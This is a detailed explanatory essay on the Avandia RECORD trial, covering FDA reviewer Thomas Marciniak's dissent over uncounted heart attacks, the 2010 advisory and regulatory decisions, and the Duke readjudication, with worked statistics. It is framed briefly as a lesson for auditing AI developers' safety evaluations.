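# Thomas Marciniak's dissent on the Avandia RECORD trial, and what it implies for auditing AI developers' safety evaluations

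## How the RECORD trial counted heart attacks

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is a pill that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored RECORD, a large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. According to the results published in 2009, patients on rosiglitazone fared no worse overall than patients on older medicines. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed several hundred of the trial's patient files and reported that heart events had been mishandled, mostly in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA then required a second count, and GSK paid a Duke University institute to do it. The second count closely matched the first, but Marciniak rejected it. The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers also run and score most of the safety tests on their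 own products.

European regulators rejected rosiglitazone in October 1999. They approved it in July 2000 but required two further studies, RECORD and one in patients who already had heart failure. Cohen (2010), in *Rosiglitazone*, used internal documents to show how thin the evidence was. One expert adviser had pointed out that no long-term study had measured hard outcomes, such as heart attacks or deaths. The European Medicines Agency told Cohen that its main worries had been anaemia, a rise in blood lipids, and weight gain that might seriously affect the heart. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes, so a drug that improved their blood sugar but damaged their hearts could do net harm. Silvio Garattini, who sat on the approving committee, told Cohen that no new evidence had arrived between the two decisions.

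### The design

Home, Pocock and colleagues published the protocol in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiac Outcomes and Regulation of Glycaemia in Diabetes (RECORD)* (2005), while the trial was under way. The patients were taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard older kinds of pill, but it no longer controlled their diabetes. A telephone system randomly assigned about half of them to add rosiglitazone to their existing pill and the rest to take metformin and a sulfonylurea together. Excluding 11 people who never took a dose, the trial had 4,447 patients, 2,220 on rosiglitazone and 2,227 controls, at more than 300 centres in Europe and Australasia. It ran from 2001 to 2008.

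RECORD was open-label, so patients and their doctors knew which drug each patient took. The investigators chose this design because blinding would have required dummy versions of five drugs at various doses, for people who often already took several other medicines. Dummy pills also couldn't have hidden the move to insulin, which the two groups made at different points. The investigators acknowledged that open-label studies "carry a risk of differential assessments of outcomes", because people who know the treatment have expectations of it. To reduce that risk, they counted deaths and hospital admissions, which seemed hard to dispute, and had a committee judge them without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

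The primary endpoint, the main outcome by which the trial would be judged, was a patient's first hospital admission or death from a cardiovascular cause. It included heart attacks, strokes, heart failure, unstable angina and amputations, among other events.

For this endpoint, RECORD was a non-inferiority trial. No trial can show that two treatments are exactly equal, so investigators decide in advance how much worse the new one may be and try to rule out anything worse. RECORD's margin was 1.20, meaning rosiglitazone would pass if the data ruled out, at the usual 95 per cent level, an event rate more than 20 per cent above the control group's.

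Hospital admissions unrelated to either drug bring the two groups' rates closer together, and so do patients who stop taking the drug. This makes it harder for a sponsor to prove a benefit but easier to pass a non-inferiority test. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2007), in *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes*, conceded that unrelated admissions could have this effect and promised extra analyses to address it. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, the drug's most prominent critic, wrote in *Setting the RECORD Straight* (2010) that the company acknowledged that 40 per cent of patients were no longer taking rosiglitazone by the end of the trial.

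### From chest pain to published number

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps from a patient's chest pain to the published count of heart attacks.

*Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) gives RECORD's definition of a myocardial infarction (MI, a heart attack), which required hospital admission, a raised blood marker of heart-muscle damage, and either typical symptoms or new changes on the electrocardiogram. The trial doctor, who knew whether the patient was on rosiglitazone, might not hear of the admission until the next scheduled visit some months later. The doctor then entered it in the case report form, the site's record of what happened to that patient. Quintiles, a contract research company appointed by GSK,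 collected and checked the forms and prepared an event file that hid the treatment. The file was supposed to contain a discharge summary or the doctor's own narrative, with the electrocardiogram and blood results. Two physicians from the endpoint committee, which consisted of five cardiologists, a neurologist and a diabetologist, read the file independently. If they disagreed, the committee decided by consensus.

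A real heart attack can drop out of this sequence at three stages.

- **Ascertainment**, the finding and recording of events. The patient never mentions a night in another hospital, or a doctor puts the pain down to indigestion and orders no blood test. Nothing enters the file.
- **Referral**, the sending of a recorded event to the committee. The file mentions chest pain and an admission, but the site does not report it as a possible endpoint and nobody at Quintiles picks it up.
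- **Adjudication**, the committee's decision. The physicians see the event and wrongly conclude that it does not meet the definition.

Blinding the committee protects only adjudication from bias. Members who do not know which drug a patient took cannot favour it, but they can judge only the cases they receive, and those depend on what a doctor who did know the drug chose to test, write down and send. Suppose each group has 70 heart attacks, and the sites report all 70 among the controls but only 60 among the patients on rosiglitazone. Even a committee that judged every case correctly would confirm 60 against 70, and the drug would appear to cut heart attacks by 14 per cent. If the sites missed ten in each group, the groups would still look equal.

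The bias can raise or lower the count. A doctor who thinks rosiglitazone is harmless may not investigate a vague symptom, while one who has read that it damages the heart may send the same patient for tests. A lapse would also be hard to spot at any one centre. RECORD ended with 120 patients who had a confirmed heart attack across more than 300 centres, so most centres had one such patient or none.

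The trial had safeguards at the earlier stages. Monitors checked site records for missing events, and Quintiles screened every report of a serious adverse event for possible endpoints. Home and colleagues stated in their 2007 paper that the Quintiles screeners did not know which treatment a patient was receiving either. The FDA was evidently not satisfied, since one stated aim of the later Duke recount, according to Lopes and colleagues, was to prepare events without any filtering by people with "knowledge (or potential knowledge)" of the treatment. The trial's rules also excluded some events. After a patient withdrew from cardiovascular follow-up, the committee processed no later events, and the trial counted only deaths, in its total for deaths from any cause. The investigators wrote that their safeguards "reduce, but do not remove, the risk of ascertainment bias".

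The low number of recorded events suggested that some had been missed. The protocol assumed that 11 per cent of controls a year would reach the primary endpoint, but by 2007 the actual rate across both groups was 3.1 per cent. Moynihan (2010), in *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science*, cites a journal editorial that called the rate "exceptionally low" and gave "incomplete ascertainment" as the most likely reason. Nissen noted that the heart attack rate was about 0.5 per cent a year, less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of a rival drug, pioglitazone. The investigators answered that they had excluded high-risk patients, that statins and blood-pressure drugs had made heart attacks rarer, and that other recent trials in diabetics had seen similar rates. Missed events and lower risk may each explain part of the low rate. But a low total does not show whether one group lost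 more events than the other, and only an uneven loss would bias the comparison.

### The results, and how to read them

The trial reported its results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other, so 1.0 means no difference and 1.14 means a rate 14 per cent higher on rosiglitazone. The 95 per cent confidence interval around it gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors such as events left out of the count.

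The FDA (2010) summarised the main finding as a hazard ratio of 0.99. The other figures below are the original results as Mahaffey and colleagues reproduce them.

| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (2,220 patients) | Controls (2,227 patients) | HR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death or hospital admission (primary) | 321 | 323 | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) |
| Heart attack | 64 | 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
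| Stroke | 46 | 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) |
| Death from any cause | 136 | 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Rosiglitazone passed on the primary endpoint because the upper limit, 1.16, was below 1.20. The heart attack result is far less informative, as it is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction to a 63 per cent increase. If the 1.20 margin had applied to heart attacks alone, the drug would have failed, with an upper limit of 1.63.

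The confidence intervals differ in width almost entirely because the numbers of events differ. For two groups of similar size, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of patients with an event. For heart attacks that is √(1/64 + 1/56), or about 0.183. Dividing and multiplying the hazard ratio of 1.14 by e^(1.96 × 0.183), which is 1.43, gives the published limits of 0.80 and 1.63. For the primary endpoint, with events in 644 patients instead of 120, the factor is 1.17.

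By the same approximation, primary events in only about a dozen more rosiglitazone patients, with no more in the control group, would have raised the upper limit to 1.20.

The trial's final paper, *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Galluzzo, Home and colleagues, 2009), acknowledged that the data on heart attacks were "inconclusive" but concluded that the drug did not raise overall cardiovascular illness or death. Healio (2009) reported that when Philip Home, who chaired the steering committee, presented the results in June 2009, he emphasised that fewer patients on rosiglitazone had died of cardiovascular causes, and fewer of heart attacks. This is a fair point in the drug's favour, because a doctor who knows which drug a patient is taking is less likely to overlook a death than any other event. But the cause of death is easier to get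 wrong, and the confidence interval for deaths from any cause still includes 1.0.

### Why so much came to hang on RECORD

In May 2007 Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone. They estimated that the risk of heart attack was 43 per cent higher on the drug, with a confidence interval of 3 to 98 per cent. GSK was then earning about $3 billion a year from rosiglitazone. The meta-analysis had weaknesses, which Home and colleagues listed. Many of the trials were small and short, were designed to measure blood sugar, and had no committee to judge heart events. RECORD, which was still running, was large and long and had such a committee.

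Two weeks later the same journal published interim results from RECORD, after an average of 3.75 years. There were 43 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 37 in the control group (HR 1.16, 0.75 to 1.81), and 38 patients against 17 had heart failure. The investigators called the heart attack data insufficient. They said they published early because silence after the meta-analysis might drive patients out of the trial and bias the reporting of events. That was a reasonable fear in an open-label trial, but publishing was also risky because every site doctor now knew the interim results with more than a year to go.

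The US Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) later traced GSK's part in this through company emails. A peer reviewer had faxed the unpublished meta-analysis to GSK, where a statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". On 23 May, the day before the company consulted RECORD's steering committee, a GSK official wrote that "we've decided to disclose the results". Another official planned what to say if the academics on the committee objected, ending with "a decision has been made—live with it". Nissen quoted that line as the company's plan for the committee. The full email is somewhat milder, because the official would first take the members' reasons back to GSK if they thought publication would fatally damage the trial. The Senate staff also found company papers from 2005 that put the yearly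 event rate at about 3.5 per cent, and concluded that GSK had known for years that the trial was too weak to settle whether Avandia was safe for the heart.

GSK rejected the report. In a first statement, it accused the staff of cherry-picking documents. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, it complained that the staff had left out RECORD's final results and insisted that the trial had enough statistical power for its primary hypothesis. According to Moynihan, GSK also maintained that the steering committee had endorsed the interim analysis before anyone carried it out. Nissen disputes this and alleges that GSK had unblinded the data two weeks before it approached the committee.

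The two sides of the argument about statistical power were largely talking about different endpoints. RECORD met its margin for cardiovascular deaths and admissions combined, but it could not settle the question about heart attacks that the meta-analysis had raised. The emails are good evidence that GSK was managing publicity under pressure, but only the patient files could show whether anyone had miscounted a heart attack. FDA rules, unlike European practice, require companies to submit the individual case reports from their trials. GSK submitted the RECORD data in August 2009, and two months later the FDA asked Marciniak to review the cardiovascular events.

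## What Marciniak found in the patient files, and the 2010 decision

Marciniak, who worked in the FDA's Division of Cardiovascular and Renal Products, could use the case report forms to check how RECORD had classified each event. But Cohen reported that one patient's file ran to 1,438 pages and most of the others to several hundred, more than the agency's statisticians could get through. At 300 pages each, the files of all 4,447 patients would total over 1.3 million pages.

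Marciniak read 549 files, 278 from patients on rosiglitazone and 271 from controls. One hundred were a random sample, and the other 449 belonged to patients whose events had caused disputes during adjudication.

Marciniak sorted the problems into 11 categories, including missed endpoints, missing information, mishandled data and failures to refer an event to the committee. He counted 70 serious problems and told Cohen that they favoured rosiglitazone four to one. Eight were failures to refer, all involving patients on rosiglitazone. Much of his concern was about patients who had left the trial or dropped out of contact, because nobody could be sure what had happened to them afterwards.

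One patient with seizures went into hospital with bleeding in the brain, and someone deleted every mention of the episode from the records. Another patient spent 67 days in hospital after a severe stroke, but the trial's record contained no sign of a cardiovascular problem. In all, Marciniak identified a dozen instances in which patients on rosiglitazone appeared to have had serious heart problems that the trial did not count.

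A dozen matters here because about that many more rosiglitazone patients with a primary event would have put RECORD at the limit of its non-inferiority margin. But only a patient's first event counted, so an omitted stroke doesn't change the total if the same patient already had a counted admission for heart failure. Most of the files Marciniak read came from patients with at least one event that had reached the committee.

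The FDA released his memorandum on 9 July 2010, four days before its outside advisers met to consider the drug. Medical Xpress' *Diabetes drug Avandia gets new setback ahead of US decision* (2010) quoted him calling the trial "inadequately designed". He wrote that if the FDA had seen the protocol in advance, "we would have judged it to be unacceptable". His main objection was to the open-label design. GSK paid the site doctors, who knew which patients were taking its drug, and Marciniak thought this might have given them an incentive to underreport problems, according to an Associated Press story in Drug Discovery and Development's *Outside Experts Advising FDA on Avandia* (2010).

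Some of the coverage misreported his figures. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* stated that one in four files had a major problem, but also gave the percentage as 13. Seventy out of 549 is 13 per cent, or about one in eight. The "one in four" is probably a misreading of the four-to-one ratio.

### Fifteen heart attacks

Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have changed GSK's result to a relative risk of 1.4 with a p-value of 0.042, so seventy problems could have affected the result even in a trial of this size. The relative risk is the share of patients with a heart attack in one group divided by the share in the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value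 is below 0.05.

Fifteen more heart attacks would change the count from 64 against 56 to 79 against 56. The rates would then be 79/2,220, or 3.56 per cent, and 56/2,227, or 2.51 per cent, a ratio of 1.42. The standard error of the difference is √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/2,220 + 1/2,227)], where *p* is the share of all patients who had a heart attack, 135/4,447. This comes to 0.51 percentage points. The difference of 1.04 points is therefore 2.03 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.042. Fourteen extra heart attacks would give 0.051, so 15 is the smallest number that brings the p-value below 0.05.

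The result depends on where the missing events fall. The table applies the same test to other assumptions.

| Heart attacks added | Rosiglitazone | Controls | Relative risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 64 | 56 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 15 on rosiglitazone | 79 | 56 | 1.42 | 0.042 |
| 20 on rosiglitazone, 5 among controls | 84 | 61 | 1.38 | just under 0.05 |
| 15 in each group | 79 | 71 | 1.12 | 0.49 |

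If the trial missed heart attacks in the same four-to-one proportion as Marciniak's 70 problems, it would have had to miss about 25 in total to hide a significant result. Missing them evenly between the two groups would hardly have changed the conclusion.

With 15 events added to the rosiglitazone arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.01 to 1.98, almost the same as in Nissen and Wolski's meta-analysis. So losing a small number of events could have turned a result that matched the meta-analysis into one that GSK could cite against it.

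Fifteen patients are only 0.7 per cent of the rosiglitazone group, but they would be nearly a fifth of the 79 who had heart attacks. The calculation also assumes that the trial counted every heart attack among the controls. Marciniak's dozen uncounted instances do not establish such a large and lopsided loss, because the calculation needs heart attacks, and the bleed and the stroke described above were not heart attacks. He had shown that RECORD's heart attack result was fragile, but not that it was wrong.

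### How much the sample can prove

The 13 per cent can't be applied to the rest of the trial, because Marciniak mostly read files that had already caused trouble, and these are likely to contain more errors than average. Only the 100 random files could support an estimate for all 4,447 patients, and 100 is too few. If the trial had lost 15 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, and about half of the random files came from that group, there would be a 71 per cent chance that those 50 files contained none of the lost heart attacks.

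The selection of files may also have concealed problems. An event could be disputed in adjudication only if it reached the committee, so a patient whose only heart attack the site never referred would not be among the 449 disputed files and could turn up only in the random sample. Even a complete reading of the case report forms could not reveal a heart attack that the site doctor never wrote down. The review could therefore detect failures of referral and adjudication, but could hardly detect failures of ascertainment.

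All eight failures to refer were in the rosiglitazone group. If such a failure were equally likely in either group, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. But failure to refer is one of 11 categories, and a reader who looks through them all has 11 chances to find a striking pattern. If each category had contained eight cases divided by coin toss, the chance of at least one falling entirely on rosiglitazone would be 1 − (255/256)¹¹, or about 4 per cent. However, failure to refer is one of the places where anyone would expect an open-label trial to go wrong, so the true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two figures.

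The overall ratio is harder to explain by chance. Marciniak read almost the same number of files from each group, and if problems were equally likely to favour either side, a split of 56 to 14 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. Something other than chance produced it, either in the trial or in the way he read the files.

Karen Mahoney, an FDA clinical reviewer, later raised the second possibility, objecting that Marciniak's review was not properly blinded because he had redacted the files himself. A person has to see a drug's name to black it out, and a reader who has seen it and already considers the trial biased may, without meaning to, search the rosiglitazone files harder or judge doubtful cases more severely. This criticism is serious, and Marciniak made much the same one of RECORD's site doctors. It applies less to the failures to refer events to the committee, because there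 is a record of which events reached it, but someone still had to judge which events deserved referral.

### The dispute inside the FDA

The advisory committee met on 13 and 14 July. After Marciniak spoke, Ellis Unger, a deputy director in the FDA's drug centre, told the members that he took the concerns seriously but that the evidence of bias was "exploratory". He found RECORD's results "largely free of bias, and very reassuring". He acknowledged that some heart attacks were missing, but said that the trial's overall survival figures were accurate and that survival was no worse on rosiglitazone.

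Unger was right that deaths are the events least likely to go missing, but they are a poor test of Marciniak's claim. Even if three of 15 missing heart attacks had been fatal, that would be three deaths among the trial's 293, and the total for deaths from any cause would probably include them already. Abraham Thomas, a member of the committee, pointed out at the meeting that a drug could cause a modest number of extra non-fatal heart attacks with no visible effect on survival in a trial of this size. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug might reasonably care more about survival than about heart attacks alone, and RECORD's figures on deaths slightly favoured rosiglitazone.

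Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) attributed part of the disagreement to different views of how far an agency reviewer should go in analysing data. "You will not find the truth in drug review unless you dig," Marciniak told Cohen. He thought most academic organisations did not realise that they would need the case report forms and other source documents as well as a trial's computer files. GSK had employed an independent statistician, as some journals require for company-sponsored trials. Marciniak did not blame statisticians for missing the flaws, because they can work only with the data they receive. Recalculating a hazard ratio from 64 and 56 heart attacks would not reveal any others that the sites had failed to send.

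GSK denied any wrongdoing. In the company's words, the FDA's own inspection of the trial had found "no evidence of systemic or pervasive findings" that would undermine RECORD's reliability. The committee's papers, listed in the FDA's *Advisory Committees* (2010), included slides from the agency's Division of Scientific Investigations.

The inspection is evidence against fabrication or general carelessness, but only weak evidence about whether 15 heart attacks were lost. Inspectors usually visit a selection of sites and compare the data with the records kept there. If 15 events were lost across more than 300 centres, at least 285 centres would have none missing. Such a loss would be neither systemic nor pervasive but would still change the heart attack result, so the inspectors and Marciniak could both have been correct.

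GSK also told the meeting that 1,600 events had gone to adjudication. That addresses any concern that the committee saw too few events, but not the charge that the events it saw were selected unevenly.

At least one criticism of the trial was unfair. Nissen told the advisers that GSK had removed silent heart attacks, which cause no symptoms at the time and show up only on a later electrocardiogram. Murray Stewart, a GSK vice president, called this a "misconception" and said silent heart attacks had never been an endpoint. RECORD's definition of a heart attack supports Stewart, because it required admission to hospital.

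David Graham, of the FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, went further than Marciniak. He wanted the drug off the market and told the advisers that RECORD could not be trusted at all. Nancy Geller, a statistician at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, saw few ways to learn anything from the trial other than having someone judge every form and event afresh.

### How the advisers voted

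Of the 33 committee members, 12 voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, ten to keep it on sale under tighter restrictions, seven to strengthen the warnings on its label and three to change nothing, while one abstained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA panel says Avandia should stay, but with restrictions* (2010). Withdrawal received the most votes of any single option, but 20 members chose options that kept the drug on sale. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) described three almost equal groups and said the FDA left the meeting with the same problem it had brought.

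The members were less divided about the risk itself. Asked whether the data raised concern about heart risk compared with pioglitazone, the rival drug in the same class, 21 answered yes, three answered no and nine could not decide. They had reasons beyond RECORD. Cardiovascular Business reported that Clifford Rosen, a committee member, pointed to a newer meta-analysis of 52 trials that suggested a 30 to 80 per cent increase in heart attacks. He also cited studies in which patients on rosiglitazone had almost 25 per cent more cardiovascular events or deaths than patients on pioglitazone. Several members told the Los Angeles Times that they favoured limiting or removing rosiglitazone because pioglitazone was available and worked as well with fewer apparent side effects.

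The committee also voted on whether TIDE should continue. TIDE was a randomised, double-blind trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone and with placebo, so it avoided the main weakness of RECORD. It had enrolled about 1,000 of a planned 16,000 patients. Nissen estimated that it would take at least eight more years and asked whether patients should wait that long. Most members still favoured continuing. Health Imaging reported the vote as 19 to 11, while the American Heart Association reported it as 20 to 10 in a statement.

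### The September decisions

The FDA announced its decision on 23 September 2010. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug centre, had received opposing recommendations from two of her offices, the Office of New Drugs and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. She "split the difference", in the words of Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010). Rosiglitazone stayed on the market under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of conditions the FDA can impose on a risky drug.

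Under the 2010 restrictions, new patients could have rosiglitazone only if other medicines did not control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone (I.M. Matters, *Rosiglitazone restricted to patients who can't take other drugs*, 2010). Their doctors had to attest to this and document it, and the patients had to read statements about the risk to the heart. People already on rosiglitazone could continue if it seemed to be helping them and they acknowledged the risks.

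Woodcock no longer found RECORD reassuring, though she did not endorse Marciniak's reading of it. "We can't rely on those results," she told reporters, as quoted by MDedge, so the questions raised by the meta-analysis "have not really been answered". In the agency's announcement, which Bioprocess Online carried as *FDA Significantly Restricts Access To The Diabetes Drug Avandia*, she justified the restrictions by citing both the safety concerns and the remaining scientific uncertainty.

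The FDA also put the whole TIDE trial on hold. In July it had barred new recruits but let existing patients continue. There is a good ethical argument against enrolling people to take a drug that most advisers thought riskier than its rival, but the hold ended the only large blinded trial that could have compared the two drugs directly. To get better evidence about rosiglitazone's effects on the heart, the agency would have to go back to RECORD's existing files.

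Europe went further and suspended the drug. The European Commission had asked for a review on 8 July, according to the EMA's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation*. The FDA released Marciniak's memorandum the next day. In Britain, the Commission on Human Medicines had voted unanimously that month for withdrawal, but the drug regulator then advised doctors by letter only to "consider alternative treatments where appropriate".

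The European Medicines Agency took harsher action than the FDA, though it had looked less closely at the patient files. It had accepted RECORD's main result in 2009. Its practice was to start from study summaries and ask companies for more data when it chose to. When Cohen questioned the agency in 2010, it acknowledged the trial's low event rate, high loss to follow-up and open-label design. The two regulators differed in how much uncertainty they would tolerate in a drug that had alternatives, and a closer reading of RECORD could not settle that difference.

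The FDA ordered GSK to convene an independent group of scientists to readjudicate RECORD from the patient records, which might still settle whether the trial had lost events unevenly. Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's principal deputy commissioner, said the aim was "to catch events that occurred" but that the sites might not have referred properly to the committee. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, Woodcock's memorandum said that if the second count produced reliable information on the risk of heart attacks, the FDA should reassess the drug's benefits and risks and reconsider further safety studies, including comparisons with pioglitazone. GSK, which would have to commission the review itself, promised its full support.

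## The Duke readjudication and the 2013 committee

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic organisation that runs and analyses clinical trials, to do the recount. *US panel wants changes to Avandia safety measures* (Perrone, 2013) reports that GSK paid it $3 million. The FDA wanted Duke to recount deaths, heart attacks and strokes. This left out hospital admissions for heart failure, unstable angina and other causes, which accounted for about half of the patients counted in RECORD's primary endpoint. Duke therefore never retested the non-inferiority result, but it could check whether GSK's files contained heart attacks the trial had not counted.

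### How Duke searched and judged the files

GSK, the FDA and Duke planned the search together, and the original trial's leaders commented on the draft protocol. Lopes and colleagues report that GSK blacked out patients' identities, their assigned treatment and any other blood-sugar drugs before it sent the files. Duke's staff checked for any of these details the company had missed. Duke received the list of who took which drug separately and kept it from the clinical team until the physicians had finished.

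A computer program first scanned the trial database for any sign of an event, including adverse event reports, withdrawal forms and records of heart procedures. It flagged 2,052 suspected heart attacks and 468 suspected strokes. Coordinators then read the paper files separately and found 49 more suspected heart attacks and 28 more suspected strokes. After setting aside duplicates, Duke's physicians judged 1,474 suspected heart attacks, 422 suspected strokes and 314 deaths. They confirmed 137 heart attacks in 128 patients, fewer than one in ten of those they judged.

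This search bypassed the referral stage, where Marciniak had found eight failures, all involving rosiglitazone patients. Duke could find events that no site doctor or Quintiles screener had recognised as possible endpoints, as long as the files contained some trace of them. It also judged non-fatal events that the original committee had not processed because they occurred after a patient had withdrawn from cardiovascular follow-up.

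Two physicians judged each event independently, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements. None of them worked for GSK or had sat on the original committee. For heart attacks, one pair applied RECORD's definition and another applied a new FDA draft definition, which did not require hospital admission. A panel judged 100 randomly chosen heart attack and stroke cases again without seeing the first verdict, and in only one case disagreed about whether an event had occurred.

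### The two counts compared

Mahaffey and colleagues set Duke's results under the original definitions beside RECORD's own. Each pair of counts gives the rosiglitazone group first.

| Outcome | Original count | Original HR (95% interval) | Duke's count | Duke's HR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
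| Death from a cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 / 71 | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 88 / 96 | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Any of these three | 154 / 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 / 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Duke counted four more heart attack patients in each group than the original committee had. Duke confirmed 11 heart attacks that the committee had not, five in patients on rosiglitazone and six among the controls, and the committee had confirmed three that Duke did not. If the trial had lost heart attacks in the same four-to-one proportion as Marciniak's 70 problems, about nine of the 11 should have been on rosiglitazone, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 1 per cent. So the imbalance he suspected did not appear in the records, at least for heart attacks.

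All four additional stroke patients were on rosiglitazone, although Mahaffey and colleagues describe the additional heart attacks and strokes as balanced between the groups. Four patients are too few to show a bias, and the control group still had more strokes in total.

The largest change was in deaths from a cardiovascular or unknown cause, which rose from 131 to 184. Most of the increase came from different judgements about the same deaths. When a patient with cancer died after months without recorded contact, the original committee tended to attribute the death to cancer, while Duke tended to call the cause unknown. Both analysis plans counted deaths from unknown causes as cardiovascular. At least 107 of Duke's 184 deaths had no established cause, and the two committees disagreed on the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged. The count of deaths from any cause does not depend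 on these judgements, and its hazard ratio did not change.

Changing the definition of a heart attack made little difference either. Under the FDA's draft definition, 72 patients on rosiglitazone and 62 controls had heart attacks (HR 1.15, 0.82 to 1.62). Duke also counted heart attack patients before the interim results came out in June 2007 and found 59 on rosiglitazone and 53 among the controls (HR 1.11, 0.77 to 1.61), so the later publicity does not explain the overall result.

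### What the files did not contain

The recount was much less successful at getting new information. Duke commissioned a worldwide search for patients who had dropped out of contact. The search added 328 person-years of follow-up for deaths, about 1.3 per cent of the total of 25,833. One person-year is one patient followed for one year.

Duke also asked the sites for missing documents. It sent 127 queries about deaths and received new data for 23. Of 70 queries about heart attacks and strokes, 19 produced new data, which changed two heart attack verdicts, one in each direction. Many sites never replied. Some research groups had disbanded, some could not get ethics approval, and some countries' rules prevented access to the records.

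The physicians considered the information insufficient for a confident decision in 35 per cent of the events they reviewed. They had enough for 94 per cent of strokes and 78 per cent of heart attacks, but only 46 per cent of deaths. Restricting the analysis to well-documented heart attacks gave 56 against 51 (HR 1.09, 0.75 to 1.60), which helps address the worry that the physicians had confirmed doubtful cases.

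Follow-up for the combined outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was complete for only 83 per cent of patients (84.5 per cent on rosiglitazone and 82.1 per cent among the controls). Later heart attacks could therefore have gone unrecorded in about 344 patients on rosiglitazone and 399 controls.

Changing the conclusion would take another 15 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and none among the controls. Added to Duke's count of 68 against 60, these would give a p-value of 0.048 on the test used earlier for Marciniak's 15 heart attacks, while another 14 would give 0.058. The hazard-ratio approximation requires 16. Fifteen heart attacks would mean about 4 per cent of the 344 rosiglitazone patients with incomplete follow-up, compared with about 3 per cent of the whole rosiglitazone group who had a confirmed heart attack during the entire trial.

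The amount of missing follow-up time gives a better sense of how likely such a loss is. Follow-up for the combined outcome came to 23,692 person-years, about 2,100 fewer than for deaths. At the trial's overall rate of 0.54 heart attacks per 100 person-years, that gap would contain about 12 heart attacks, perhaps five or six of them on rosiglitazone. The estimate is rough because some of the gap is time after a patient's first event and because people who leave trials are often sicker than those who stay. Still, losing 15 heart attacks from the rosiglitazone group and none from the control group would require a heart attack rate nearly three times the average among the rosiglitazone patients and extraordinary luck among the controls.

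So missing events among patients who left the trial probably do not hide a significant result alone. But the calculation does not cover heart attacks that site doctors overlooked in patients who attended every visit. Mahaffey and colleagues were confident that they had processed every event the sites reported, but acknowledged that the number of unreported events was unknown. Duke had repeated referral and adjudication under better conditions, but could not repeat ascertainment.

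### Marciniak's second dissent

Marciniak rejected Duke's readjudication in a memorandum dated 23 April 2013. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA briefing holds sharp criticisms about Avandia review* lists his five objections: that Duke had a poor track record of detecting problems and dealing with fraud, that the readjudication was not independent, added very little information and gave no reassurance about safety, and that the RECORD trial remained flawed.

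The objection about independence was partly about who supplied the data. Marciniak told the advisers that GSK might not have given Duke complete data and that the FDA should have sent the data itself, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013). There was some reason to worry, because GSK had pleaded guilty in July 2012 to failing to report certain safety data on Avandia to the FDA, including data from RECORD, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013). Sending Duke the agency's own copy would have been an easy way to guard against GSK withholding data from Duke alone. It would not have helped if GSK had withheld the same records from the FDA, which Marciniak also alleged.

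However, incomplete files cannot easily explain why Duke failed to confirm Marciniak's earlier suspicion. He had found his 70 problems in case report forms that GSK submitted. If those forms had recorded many heart attacks that were never referred for adjudication, mostly in one arm of the trial, Duke should have found them when it searched the same forms. Steven Nissen called it "a foregone conclusion" that Duke would get a similar answer from GSK's dossiers. That is true of events missing from the dossiers, but not of events the trial recorded and failed to refer.

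His objection to Duke's industry funding is weaker as evidence. GSK's payment and Duke's wider dependence on drug companies are reasons to check the work, but they don't show that it contains an error. Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the recount, had received research grants and consultant fees from GSK, and three leaders of the original trial co-wrote the published reports. GSK had no part in judging the events, but its representatives reviewed the manuscripts for accuracy.

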